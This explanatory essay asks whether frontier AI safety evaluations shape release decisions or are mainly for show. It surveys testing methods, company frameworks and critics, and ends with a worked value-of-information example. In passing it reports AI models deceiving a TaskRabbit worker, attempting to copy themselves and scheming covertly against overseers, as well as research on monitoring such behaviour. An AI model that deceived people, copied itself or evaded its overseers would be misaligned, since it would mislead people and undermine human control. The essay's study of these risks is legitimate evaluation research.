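# Do AI model evaluations inform decisions, or are they performed for show?

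## What are model evaluations, and what are they said to be for?

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of a system that contains one, run to support a claim about it. The claim might be that this version writes better code than the last, or that it could not help a terrorist make a pathogen. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and publish many of the results. Government institutes, non-profit organisations and academics also run tests. The developers say the results guide what they release and how they protect it. Critics say the tests mostly produce scores and charts that nobody acts on.

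### Kinds of test

The simplest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a benchmark called TASTE, which measures how well a model judges proposals for AI safety research. According to Business Standard, the tested model agreed with experienced human researchers in 60 per cent of cases.

Tests for danger usually measure either what a model can do or what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which set much of the field's vocabulary, drew this distinction. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the testers give it a fair chance. METR, a Californian non-profit, began by testing for self-replication, meaning whether a model could earn money, use it to obtain computing power and run more copies of itself. According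 to TIME in March 2024, METR's researchers searched for the prompts that brought out the best performance, gave the model useful tools, and trained it further on component tasks such as searching through many files. This work is known as elicitation, and a reassuring result depends on it, because a model that fails with every advantage probably cannot succeed without them, whereas testers learn little from a failure after a half-hearted attempt.

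A propensity evaluation (Shevlane and colleagues call it an "alignment evaluation") instead tests what a model tends to do with its abilities. Anthropic has one AI model play a user and converse with the model under test, so the exchange can develop differently each time. In one example, the user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The model under test fails if it replies inappropriately at any point. *ANCHOR* (2026) extends the idea to agents that operate a computer through its command line, and tests whether they will help malicious users with tasks such as committing financial fraud or developing a bioweapon.

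In red teaming, testers attack the model as an adversary would, without a fixed list of tasks. They use misleading instructions, role-play and persistent questioning to see which attacks work. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that before launching GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months.

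An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a threshold that calls for this comparison. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating a known threat, relative to the tools available in 2021. To test that directly, an experimenter would recruit people with a basic technical background, give half of them the model and the other half only the older tools, set both groups the same harmless laboratory or planning task, and compare how many succeed. The difference between the groups is the uplift. A model's score on a biology exam doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show how well people can use the model's answers.

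### Who runs them

Developers do most of the testing. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this internal testing, because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than outsiders get. They also called for outside researchers and independent auditors. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen of them in the world.

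METR is among the oldest evaluators. The page presenting its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, and involved no company. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them.

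Apollo Research, another specialist group, focuses on whether models act covertly against their developers' intentions. In November 2026 it agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the claims Apollo will examine: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its overseers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The British government has a dedicated testing body, the UK AI Security Institute. University researchers build benchmarks, and some also evaluate models.

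### How safety testing became routine

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing model evaluations, and founded ARC Evals, the group that became METR. By March 2023 it had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-replication before their wide release. During the GPT-4 tests, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, written by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, was published that May. It proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities throughout a model's life and let the results inform, or even bind, decisions about training, release and security.

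Governments took up the idea within months. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report test results to the American government. In November, the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, gave developers of the most powerful systems a responsibility to ensure safety through testing. But a few months later, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that "the evals are not ready."

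Companies meanwhile wrote the idea into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link test results to safeguards or release decisions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the first of its five elements was "Tracking catastrophic risk level via evaluations". Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt a framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies differ, but METR found recurring elements: full elicitation of a model's capabilities, a timetable for testing, and conditions for halting development.

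Developers now usually publish test results when they release a model, in a report called a system card. These reports have grown longer. For Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, Google issued a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report. NPR notes, however, that developers can give little detail about how they reached their results.

### From threat to action

All the frameworks promise the same chain of steps. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets it out as follows.

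1. The company names a threat. It looks for the "main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm", and does so for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and a fourth area that joins automated AI research with misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). It then defines Critical Capability Levels, each being "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" for the harm to come about.
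2. It builds a test. "Early warning evaluations" probe the specific scenarios from the first step and estimate how near the model is to the critical level.
3. It elicits the model's abilities, with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps; inference compute is the computing power it spends while answering.
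4. It compares the result with a threshold. The threshold that matters here is an "alert threshold", which should give warning if the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Expert opinion can count towards it alongside scores.
5. It acts. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan, in most cases built on security measures that stop outsiders from stealing the model and deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring. If the model has reached a critical level, the company draws up a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its setting, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

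Only the last of these steps changes anything outside the laboratory, and its wording gives the company the most discretion. If Google DeepMind judges that the risks remain acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the response plan "may include updating the alert threshold". That can be sensible if the alert is too sensitive, but it also means that an alert can lead to a new alert level and no new safeguard. In deciding what risk is acceptable, the company may also consider what other companies' public models can already do. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and the newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

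OpenAI's 2025 framework has firmer language at the top of its scale. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026, when internal tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned outside testing before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. By then it was also rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). According to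 the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the document dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were now approaching or crossing thresholds first written then.

### The purposes claimed

People most often say that evaluations are for deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework, "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". Shevlane and colleagues thought an assessment before deployment should establish "whether or not the model is safe to deploy", and they accepted that the answer might be no.

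The same assessment should also determine which safeguards to use, or in their words the "appropriate guardrails for ensuring the deployment is safe". This takes more detail than a yes-or-no decision, because someone designing safeguards needs to know which tasks the model is good at, for whom, and how a user might get round a refusal. In response to a strong result in hacking or biology, a developer may make the model decline certain requests from the general public and guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely.

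Evaluations can also help developers improve training. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defines them to include tests at checkpoints during training as well as tests before and after release. A developer who finds a fault at a checkpoint can still change the training data or method. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers should fix the underlying problem and not make "superficial changes to how the model scores on the available evaluations".

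Evaluators also want to forecast. The 2023 paper advised developers to test weaker models before a large training run and "try to forecast the results from the planned training run". Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also depend on a forecast, since they have to allow for progress between assessments.

METR puts the public first, describing its current proposal as one for "better informing the public about loss-of-control risks from frontier AI development". It also says it evaluates models partly "to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements", so some of its reports test the procedure as much as the model. The remaining purpose is to support law. Shevlane and colleagues wanted regulators to build these tests into rules on deployment. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI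 Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. So far, though, European law only recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators.

Evaluations also serve to compare products and attract attention, though the policies seldom mention these uses. A high score on a hard programming or science test is a selling point, and because dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, even a worrying result is a sign to customers and rivals that a model is strong. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a company might cut back on safety to catch up if it learned from a competitor's results that it was falling behind. Publicity can also shape a safety report. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained that Google compared Argon with different predecessors on different measures, so that the new model always came out ahead. He found the clearest case in the figures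 for sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user.

A single test rarely suits all these purposes. A developer can quickly repeat a count of how often a model refuses harmful requests, and so catch a safeguard that broke between two versions, but the count is poor evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It may score well, but a person in distress may need a sympathetic reply and a way to reach human help. Publishing the questions lets outsiders check a score, but the test no longer indicates risk once those questions enter the training data. If the testers keep the questions secret, the test stays useful for deciding on release, but the public has to trust the result. METR's self-replication tests of 2023 and 2024 could support a decision to release a model because the models did badly even with every advantage.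 The same poor results made the tests of little use to anyone choosing between products.

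## What does the charge that evaluations are for show claim?

Critics have accused AI testing of being a performance since at least January 2024, when Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre means precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much; the usual example is the airport checkpoint. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers surveyed the research literature and compared public accounts of six exercises, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a mass event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises had little in common. Some testers looked for specific risks to national security, others for anything "harmful". Crowdworkers with limited time kept repeating the attacks that worked easily, so more complex ones may have gone untried. Only three of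 the six accounts gave examples of the bad behaviour testers found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming, as companies and officials described it in public, did more to calm regulators than to solve a problem, though they acknowledged that companies might be doing it well in private.

Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), called such scepticism healthy and answered it with case studies from its own work simulating real attacks on whole products. A few months later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found that most red-teaming effort focused narrowly on technical flaws in models.

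By then critics had widened the charge from red teaming to evaluations in general. It contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests do not measure what people take them to measure | Scores that shift with small changes in the set-up, or that don't match what models do in use | Scores that predict behaviour in settings the testers had not tried |
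| The results do not inform decisions | Companies and governments that act the same way whatever the result | A release, safeguard or law that a result changed |
| The tests serve other ends, such as publicity | Companies or evaluators that pick tests for effect and leave out awkward results | Full publication of results that cost the publisher something |
| The tests displace better work | Money, staff or political attention that moved from regulation to testing | Laws that depend on the tests, or funders who would not have paid for the alternative |

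Any of these claims can be true even if everyone involved is sincere. A team can design a careful test, believe in it and report the result honestly, but the test is still for show if the company would have released the same model with the same safeguards whatever the result.

A critic can also accept one claim and reject another. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), warns that people already base high-stakes decisions about regulation, funding and deployment on questionable readings of benchmarks. If this is right, results do inform decisions, but they inform them badly.

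### The tests do not measure

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (July 2024) that much of the field reasoned, "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." He presented the thread as a set of concerns rather than firm conclusions. He judged a proposed evaluation on four criteria.

1. Testers can measure the thing rigorously. A laboratory test of a model won't predict its economic or scientific impact, because that depends on how people deploy it and on the society around it. The test should also be simple, since every arbitrary choice gives its designers another chance to get the result they wanted.
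2. The test gives information across a wide range of ability. A pass-or-fail test, such as the Turing test, tells people something only around the time that models begin to pass.
3. The ability is clearly worrying. Hacking and deception qualify. Ngo thought that automated machine-learning research worried only those who already believed AI could cause human extinction.
4. The result leads to a useful response. A good test marks a point at which people will act, and if nobody knows what the action would be, working that out is often worth more than building the test.

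He often saw proposals that failed all four. His example of an ability that isn't worrying was automated AI research, but Google DeepMind's framework now lists it among its main threats. Readers objected at the time that many people dismiss runaway AI as science fiction, and that machines doing AI research would make it seem much less far-fetched.

Ngo feared that safety evaluations could make guesses look like measurements, as he thought some AI forecasts did. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, for example, had estimated when AI would transform society by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation done by brains and by evolution. Ngo thought that forecasts of this kind involve so many free choices that forecasters can reach almost any answer. One reply was that the report had worked well enough as an upper limit on how long transformative AI would take, and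 that people were wrong to read it as a best estimate. Evaluators have less freedom than forecasters because the model actually attempts the tasks, but they still choose the tasks, the pass mark and how to word the result.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a different limit in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Testing can establish that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a failed attempt doesn't rule the ability out, because better elicitation might succeed. Testers can also only infer what future models will do from the models they have. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could assess some risks from human misuse with much more effort, but that risks from misaligned models might prove intractable to assess. On this view, evaluations can reveal that a model is dangerous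 but can't establish that it is safe, although people used METR's early self-replication results as evidence of safety.

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from a testing body, the UK AI Security Institute. Its report on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, found that many "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions. It compared them with studies from the 1970s in which excited researchers read too much into the signs that chimpanzees made. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, took the report to show a flawed methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines". The institute's researchers replied that weak methods call for better science and are no reason to stop. Sacks also conflated bad design with a wish for publicity, though a test can be badly designed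 without anyone having wanted a headline.

David Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts much of the technical criticism but draws the opposite conclusion. He grants that scores vary with the prompt and the version of the model, that newer models have often seen the questions in training, and that "human level" means little unless we know which humans took the test and how long they had. But he argues that people can go wrong by ignoring evaluations as well as by trusting them. Those who ignored them have repeatedly said that AI would not manage some task, and then seen it do so. He argues that the first piece of data is the most valuable, and that policymakers who refuse imperfect tests will usually end up with no evidence at all.

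Manheim has a professional stake in the matter because he is head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. He also qualifies his argument that even bad evaluations help, saying they do so "especially when those receiving the information understand what is being evaluated". By his own account, readers often can't understand this, because many companies publish too little about what they tested and how. A weak test is probably better than no test if it is clearly described, but it may not be if readers take it for a strong one.

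### The results do not inform

Evaluators set this standard themselves. Beth Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, gave two likely reasons why someone might go ahead with a catastrophic model. They might wrongly think it safe, or know the risk but feel that a rival was about to do something worse. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. It could also ease the pressure from rivals if companies agreed in advance what safeguard would be sufficient for each result, because each could then expect the others to take the same precaution. Critics say that tests were developed without these agreed responses.

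Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argued around the end of 2024 that evaluations do harm when their results don't affect whether a model is released. He leaves aside the tests' technical quality. No jurisdiction then required a model to achieve particular results before release, he wrote, and the companies' own commitments were vague, so models came out despite fairly alarming results. Evaluators knew they had little say and seldom recommended anything. Each such release made everyone more used to doing nothing. If people later debated whether a worrying result should delay a model, Leicht suggested, opponents of delay could say that evaluators had also worried about o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and that it had come out anyway and harmed nobody. The two cases might be quite different, but the comparison is easy to make and hard to rebut. He concluded that wider use of evaluations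 might make matters worse.

Leicht also thought evaluators had to decide whether their findings showed serious danger now or only where the technology was heading. In the first case, they should have been demanding that companies stop, though he didn't believe the danger was that great. In the second, reporting each result dramatically used up credibility they would need later. He proposed that every evaluation end in a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and state whether it concerned the model at hand or the trend. Someone other than the evaluator could write the recommendation. People could later check whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

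The mechanism is plausible, but Leicht offers no evidence that people have become harder to alarm. Seeing many results could instead make officials better at picking out a serious one. To find out, someone would have to compare reactions to similar findings a few years apart. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its Astra work after internal tests, even though Leicht would have expected companies to grow more indifferent over the preceding several years.

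Another of Leicht's objections applies even if people pay attention. He calls it the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can look like either animal. Suppose testers report that a model tried to copy itself to another computer after they told it to pursue its goal at any cost. People who already feared this will focus on the attempt, while sceptics will focus on the instruction. Both sides become more confident but get no closer to agreeing on a threshold. This counts against Manheim's view that even a poor test adds something, at least where the audience has already taken sides. Leicht proposed giving more prominence to tests of what models tend to do without such prompting and, for misuse, to how much harm a model's help would add.

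In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay published after February 2026, Gabriel Alfour argues that outside evaluations cannot work without laws behind them. He starts from Apollo Research's explanation of how it expects its tests to reduce risk. Apollo's first two assumptions are that regulations will require independent audits and will require action after a worrying result. Alfour answers, "There is no such regulation." Without it, he says, nobody has to act on a finding of danger, and he knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. He concludes that the tests are worth little until governments ban dangerous capabilities.

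Readers replied that some rules do exist, naming the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and laws in Texas and South Korea. One said that evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. These laws disprove the flat statement that there is no regulation, but they do less to weaken Alfour's argument. As one reader pointed out, the code of practice that accompanies the European Act calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks, but companies choose whether to sign the code, and a duty to run a test or publish its result is weaker than a duty to act on the result.

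Results can also inform people who have no power to stop a release. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had argued that no scientific result would make advocacy unnecessary. Lawmakers know too little about frontier AI to act on a finding alone, she said, so it has to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. (She explained her view at length in a March 2025 interview, released as *Low effort podcast #3* (2026).) Jim Babcock replied that experts also use evaluations to keep track of where the technology stands. A safety researcher who changes plans after seeing a result has used it to make a decision, but this is a much smaller use than the ones the companies claim in their frameworks.

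Manheim concedes the critics' premise that information is "in a formal sense valueless" if it changes nobody's conduct. He thinks safety frameworks and regulation are slowly connecting test results to decisions, though the tests change faster than the frameworks that are meant to use them.

### The tests serve other ends

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, observe that companies and officials use the same evaluations as marketing, as instruments of government, and as evidence for or against regulation. When GPT-4 passed a bar exam, the headlines served as advertising for the model, although passing the exam is not the same as practising law. They are more concerned with the authority given to evaluations. A technical standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization, gets its authority from a procedure in which experts deliberate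 and affected groups take part. Companies and agencies describe AI evaluations in the language of standards, but the people who build evaluations seldom follow such a procedure and often work in isolation. Decisions about whose safety matters then pass from specialists in privacy, civil rights or consumer protection to AI experts, many of whom work for the companies.

Abdu and Jacobs cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money for measurement. They read this as a case for delaying regulation. It could equally be a statement of what regulation would need, since inspectors can't enforce a rule with tests that don't work. Their evidence is mostly what companies and officials say, so it shows how people justify evaluations better than it shows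 what effect the results have had. They do not want to abolish the practice. "Governance by evaluation is not the problem," they write, and they want the political choices inside it brought into the open.

Publicity can also influence which tests evaluators run. Leicht noticed that a model that schemes in 1 per cent of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that schemes in 50 per cent. Evaluators who want attention therefore have little reason to establish the rate, although it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use the model. Companies also gain from such headlines, and they can decide which findings to feature and which evaluators get access.

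Funders may have their own reasons for liking tests. A grant for an evaluation produces something the funder can point to, while theoretical research may produce nothing tangible and policy work may not change any policy. Companies welcome new tests, so the funder can also expect someone to use the evaluation and can stay on good terms with the industry. This is speculation about motives, and nobody has backed it with figures on grants. A related complaint, which is easier to check, is that every new test gives companies another score to raise, and if the test measures general ability, a charity has paid for something that a company would have bought for itself. Whether that matters depends on the test, since a safety funder would want companies to compete to make models that invent fewer facts or resist disinformation better.

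None of these motives makes a result false or stops anyone from using it. A company may publish a model's score on a hacking test to impress customers, and also tighten its safeguards because of that score. The charge becomes serious when people choose which tests to run and which results to leave out for the sake of publicity or friendship.

### The tests displace better work

A useless test does more harm if it takes people and money away from better work. Alfour says evaluations do this, because the same people and money could have gone to campaigning for binding rules. The first alternative he recommends to people who fund or work on evaluations is ControlAI, a policy group. He advises ControlAI and co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

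Alfour also argues that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. When experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme might kill everyone, Alfour thinks those who run it should have to prove that it won't. Evaluators instead let companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, which leaves charities and public agencies to prove the danger. The tests also can't show that a system is safe, as the UK AI Security Institute admits when it says that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'".

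Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell share part of this worry in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They call evidence irreplaceable but argue that governments that demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks. Delay also makes the evidence harder to gather.

But evaluators did not put the burden of proof on people who want new rules. In common-law countries a company may do what no law forbids, so anyone who wants a new rule already has to persuade legislators. Testing can also be used to shift the burden to companies. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that companies should have to develop tests that can prove their models safe. OpenAI's pause over Astra was a step toward this, since no outsider first had to prove that the model had reached the Critical level. Alfour is therefore objecting to one way of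 using tests, in which a missing or inconclusive result counts as permission.

His critics also dispute that testing and regulation compete. Legislators find it hard to pass a rule that nobody knows how to carry out, and one purpose of building up evaluators was to have the methods ready. With these organisations in place, a law need only require what companies now do voluntarily. One reader of Alfour's essay compared this to the history of American drug regulation. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration much stronger powers over new medicines in 1962, and earlier laws had made this possible. The example also supports Alfour, because the 1962 law passed only after public outcry over a drug disaster.

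Another reader, who thought the essay overstated its case, raised a drawback of evaluations that Alfour had left out. Many people like evaluations because they seem cooperative, since the evaluator only reports facts, while campaigning makes enemies. But a true report that some model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may make a listener who knows little about AI more complacent, and that person may later wish someone had pressed the matter harder.

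To show displacement, someone would have to establish what funders and staff would have done otherwise, and compare what each kind of work achieves. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) provides a little of that comparison. It reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign for binding regulation. That is a good result for a small group, but lawmakers who endorse binding rules will still have to decide what a company must demonstrate before it may release a model, and who will check.

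## When is a test result worth having?

Manheim's concession that information is worthless if it doesn't change what anyone does is a standard result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. The value of information from a test is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out if they make it with the result than without it.

Howard (1966), an engineer at Stanford University, set out the method in *Information Value Theory*. He objected to theories that measured information by probabilities alone, because they would treat the news that a person had lost all his savings as no more informative than news of an equally unlikely supper. His example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid, and he calculated what it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal each. The range of possible rival bids was only twice as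 wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival's bid was worth 27 times as much. It would let the company choose whether to win the contract, while knowing its own costs would only keep it out of unprofitable work.

Doctors follow the same principle. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, advises them to order a test only when the result could change the patient's treatment. A man with typical angina, a chest pain closely linked to exertion, has about a 90 per cent chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98 per cent and a normal one lowers it to 76 per cent. Most physicians would start treatment at well below 76 per cent, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

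### A worked release decision

A company can reason the same way about releasing a model. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning that releasing it would cause serious harm. Releasing a safe model is worth +10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −100, and withholding the model is worth 0. Without a test, the expected value of release is (0.96 × 10) − (0.04 × 100) = 5.6. This is more than the 0 from withholding it, so the company should release the model.

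If the chance of danger is *p*, release is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1 per cent. A test can therefore improve this decision only if some result would raise the company's estimate above 9.1 per cent.

Tests make two kinds of error. A miss is a dangerous model that passes, and a false alarm is a safe model that the test flags. Suppose the test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models in this position, the results would be:

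| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Safe | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 flagged models, 24 are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance of danger from 4 to 20 per cent. Although a flagged model is still probably safe, the possible harm is large enough that the company should withhold it. Of the 880 models that pass, 16 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance to about 1.8 per cent and the company should release the model.

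If it follows the test, it releases 864 safe models, each with a benefit of 10, and 16 dangerous ones, each with a harm of 100. The 120 models it withholds produce neither. The average net benefit is 7.04 per model, compared with 5.6 without the test, so the test is worth 1.44 per model. That figure is the harm avoided by stopping 24 dangerous models (2,400) minus the benefit lost by withholding 96 safe ones (960), divided by all 1,000 models.

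Howard used his clairvoyant to find the most any test could be worth. Here, an error-free test would stop all 40 dangerous models and none of the safe ones, which gives an average of 9.6, so perfect information is worth 4. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this maximum from the value of a particular study, which is worth running if its value exceeds its cost. The company should run its imperfect test if the whole cost, including any delay to the release, is less than 1.44.

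These calculations assume that the company is neutral about risk, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 is exactly as bad as losing 1 for certain. When a decision-maker isn't risk-neutral, analysts sometimes define the value of information as the most the decision-maker should pay for it, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*.

### How a test loses its value

Suppose the test still catches 60 per cent of dangerous models but now flags 30 per cent of safe ones. It flags 24 dangerous models and 288 safe ones, so a flag raises the chance of danger to only about 7.7 per cent. This is below the 9.1 per cent threshold, so the company should release the model whether or not it passes, and the test is worth nothing. If the company withheld every flagged model anyway, it would do worse than with no test, because it would avoid 2,400 of harm but give up 2,880 of benefit.

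Physicians update the chance of disease after a positive test by stating it as odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is the proportion of sick people who test positive divided by the proportion of healthy people who do. The same calculation is a quick way to check whether a flag matters. In the release example, the odds of danger start at 1 to 24, and release stops being worthwhile at 1 to 10, so a flag must multiply the odds by more than 2.4 to change the decision. The original test has a likelihood ratio of 6 (60 per cent divided by 10 per cent), which is enough, but the test with more false alarms has a ratio of only 2. To know whether to act on a flag, a company therefore needs the test's false alarm rate as well as the share of dangerous models it would catch.

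False alarms can do damage beyond the decision at hand. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict test can deprive people of a model's benefits and lead them to distrust the test when a real danger appears. The 1.44 in the example doesn't include this damage.

A test can also be worthless because it misses too many dangerous models. Suppose false alarms stay at 10 per cent but the test catches only 20 per cent of dangerous models. Then 32 of the 40 dangerous models pass, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 4 to about 3.6 per cent. A flag raises the chance to 7.7 per cent, as in the previous case, so the company should again release either way. If the company announced that its model had passed this test, the announcement would be true but would give the public almost no reason to feel safer.

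A test with no errors is also worth nothing if the company will release the model regardless, for example because it has promised customers a launch date. The company would know for certain whether the model was dangerous, but the expected outcome would still be 5.6. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a general version of this for firms that monitor AI agents already in use. If a firm cannot make repairs, or has set its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no gross value however large or frequent the tests are, so its net value is minus its cost.

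Another definition separates the quality of information from how people use it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. On this definition, the error-free test is still worth 4, even if the company releases regardless and gains none of that value. Better test design can raise the potential value, but the company must be willing to change its decision to gain any of it.

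Even a decision-maker who is open to persuasion may start out too confident for the test to change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), showed that a doctor should order a test only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat. For the original release test, the equivalent thresholds are about 1.6 and 18.4 per cent. An optimist who puts the danger at 1 per cent would release even after a flag, and a pessimist who puts it at 30 per cent would withhold even after a pass. Both choices are reasonable given those starting estimates. The test is worth most, about 4.5, to someone who puts the danger at 9.1 per cent and can't decide between releasing and withholding.

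This gives a simpler reason than Leicht's "rabbit-duck problem" for why test results often fail to settle arguments about AI risk. The two camps may read a result the same way and still find it too weak to change what either wants to do. Choosing the starting probability is also hard. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes the physician's estimate as largely guesswork in practice, although physicians can at least recall similar patients and look up how common a disease is.

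### Showing presence and showing absence

Barnett and Thiergart point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failed attempt doesn't rule out an ability, and that a success is a lower bound on what a model can do. This limits what a company can conclude from a pass. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly separates competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it).

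Barnett and Thiergart's best example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, initially exploited 5 per cent of the benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data than a block of memory can hold. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several. The original 5 per cent was correct as a lower bound on the model's ability but would have been badly wrong as an estimate of its limit.

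In the worked example, the company could conclude from a pass that danger was less likely because it already knew that the test caught 60 per cent of dangerous models. Physicians know that the exercise test catches about 70 per cent of coronary artery disease because researchers gave the same patients a definitive test, an X-ray examination of the arteries. AI evaluators have no definitive test, since they have no established method for checking whether they have brought out everything a model can do. They have to assume a catch rate, because they can't work it out from a pass. With false alarms at 10 per cent, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.2 per cent if the test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models, but only to 3.6 per cent if it catches 20 per cent.

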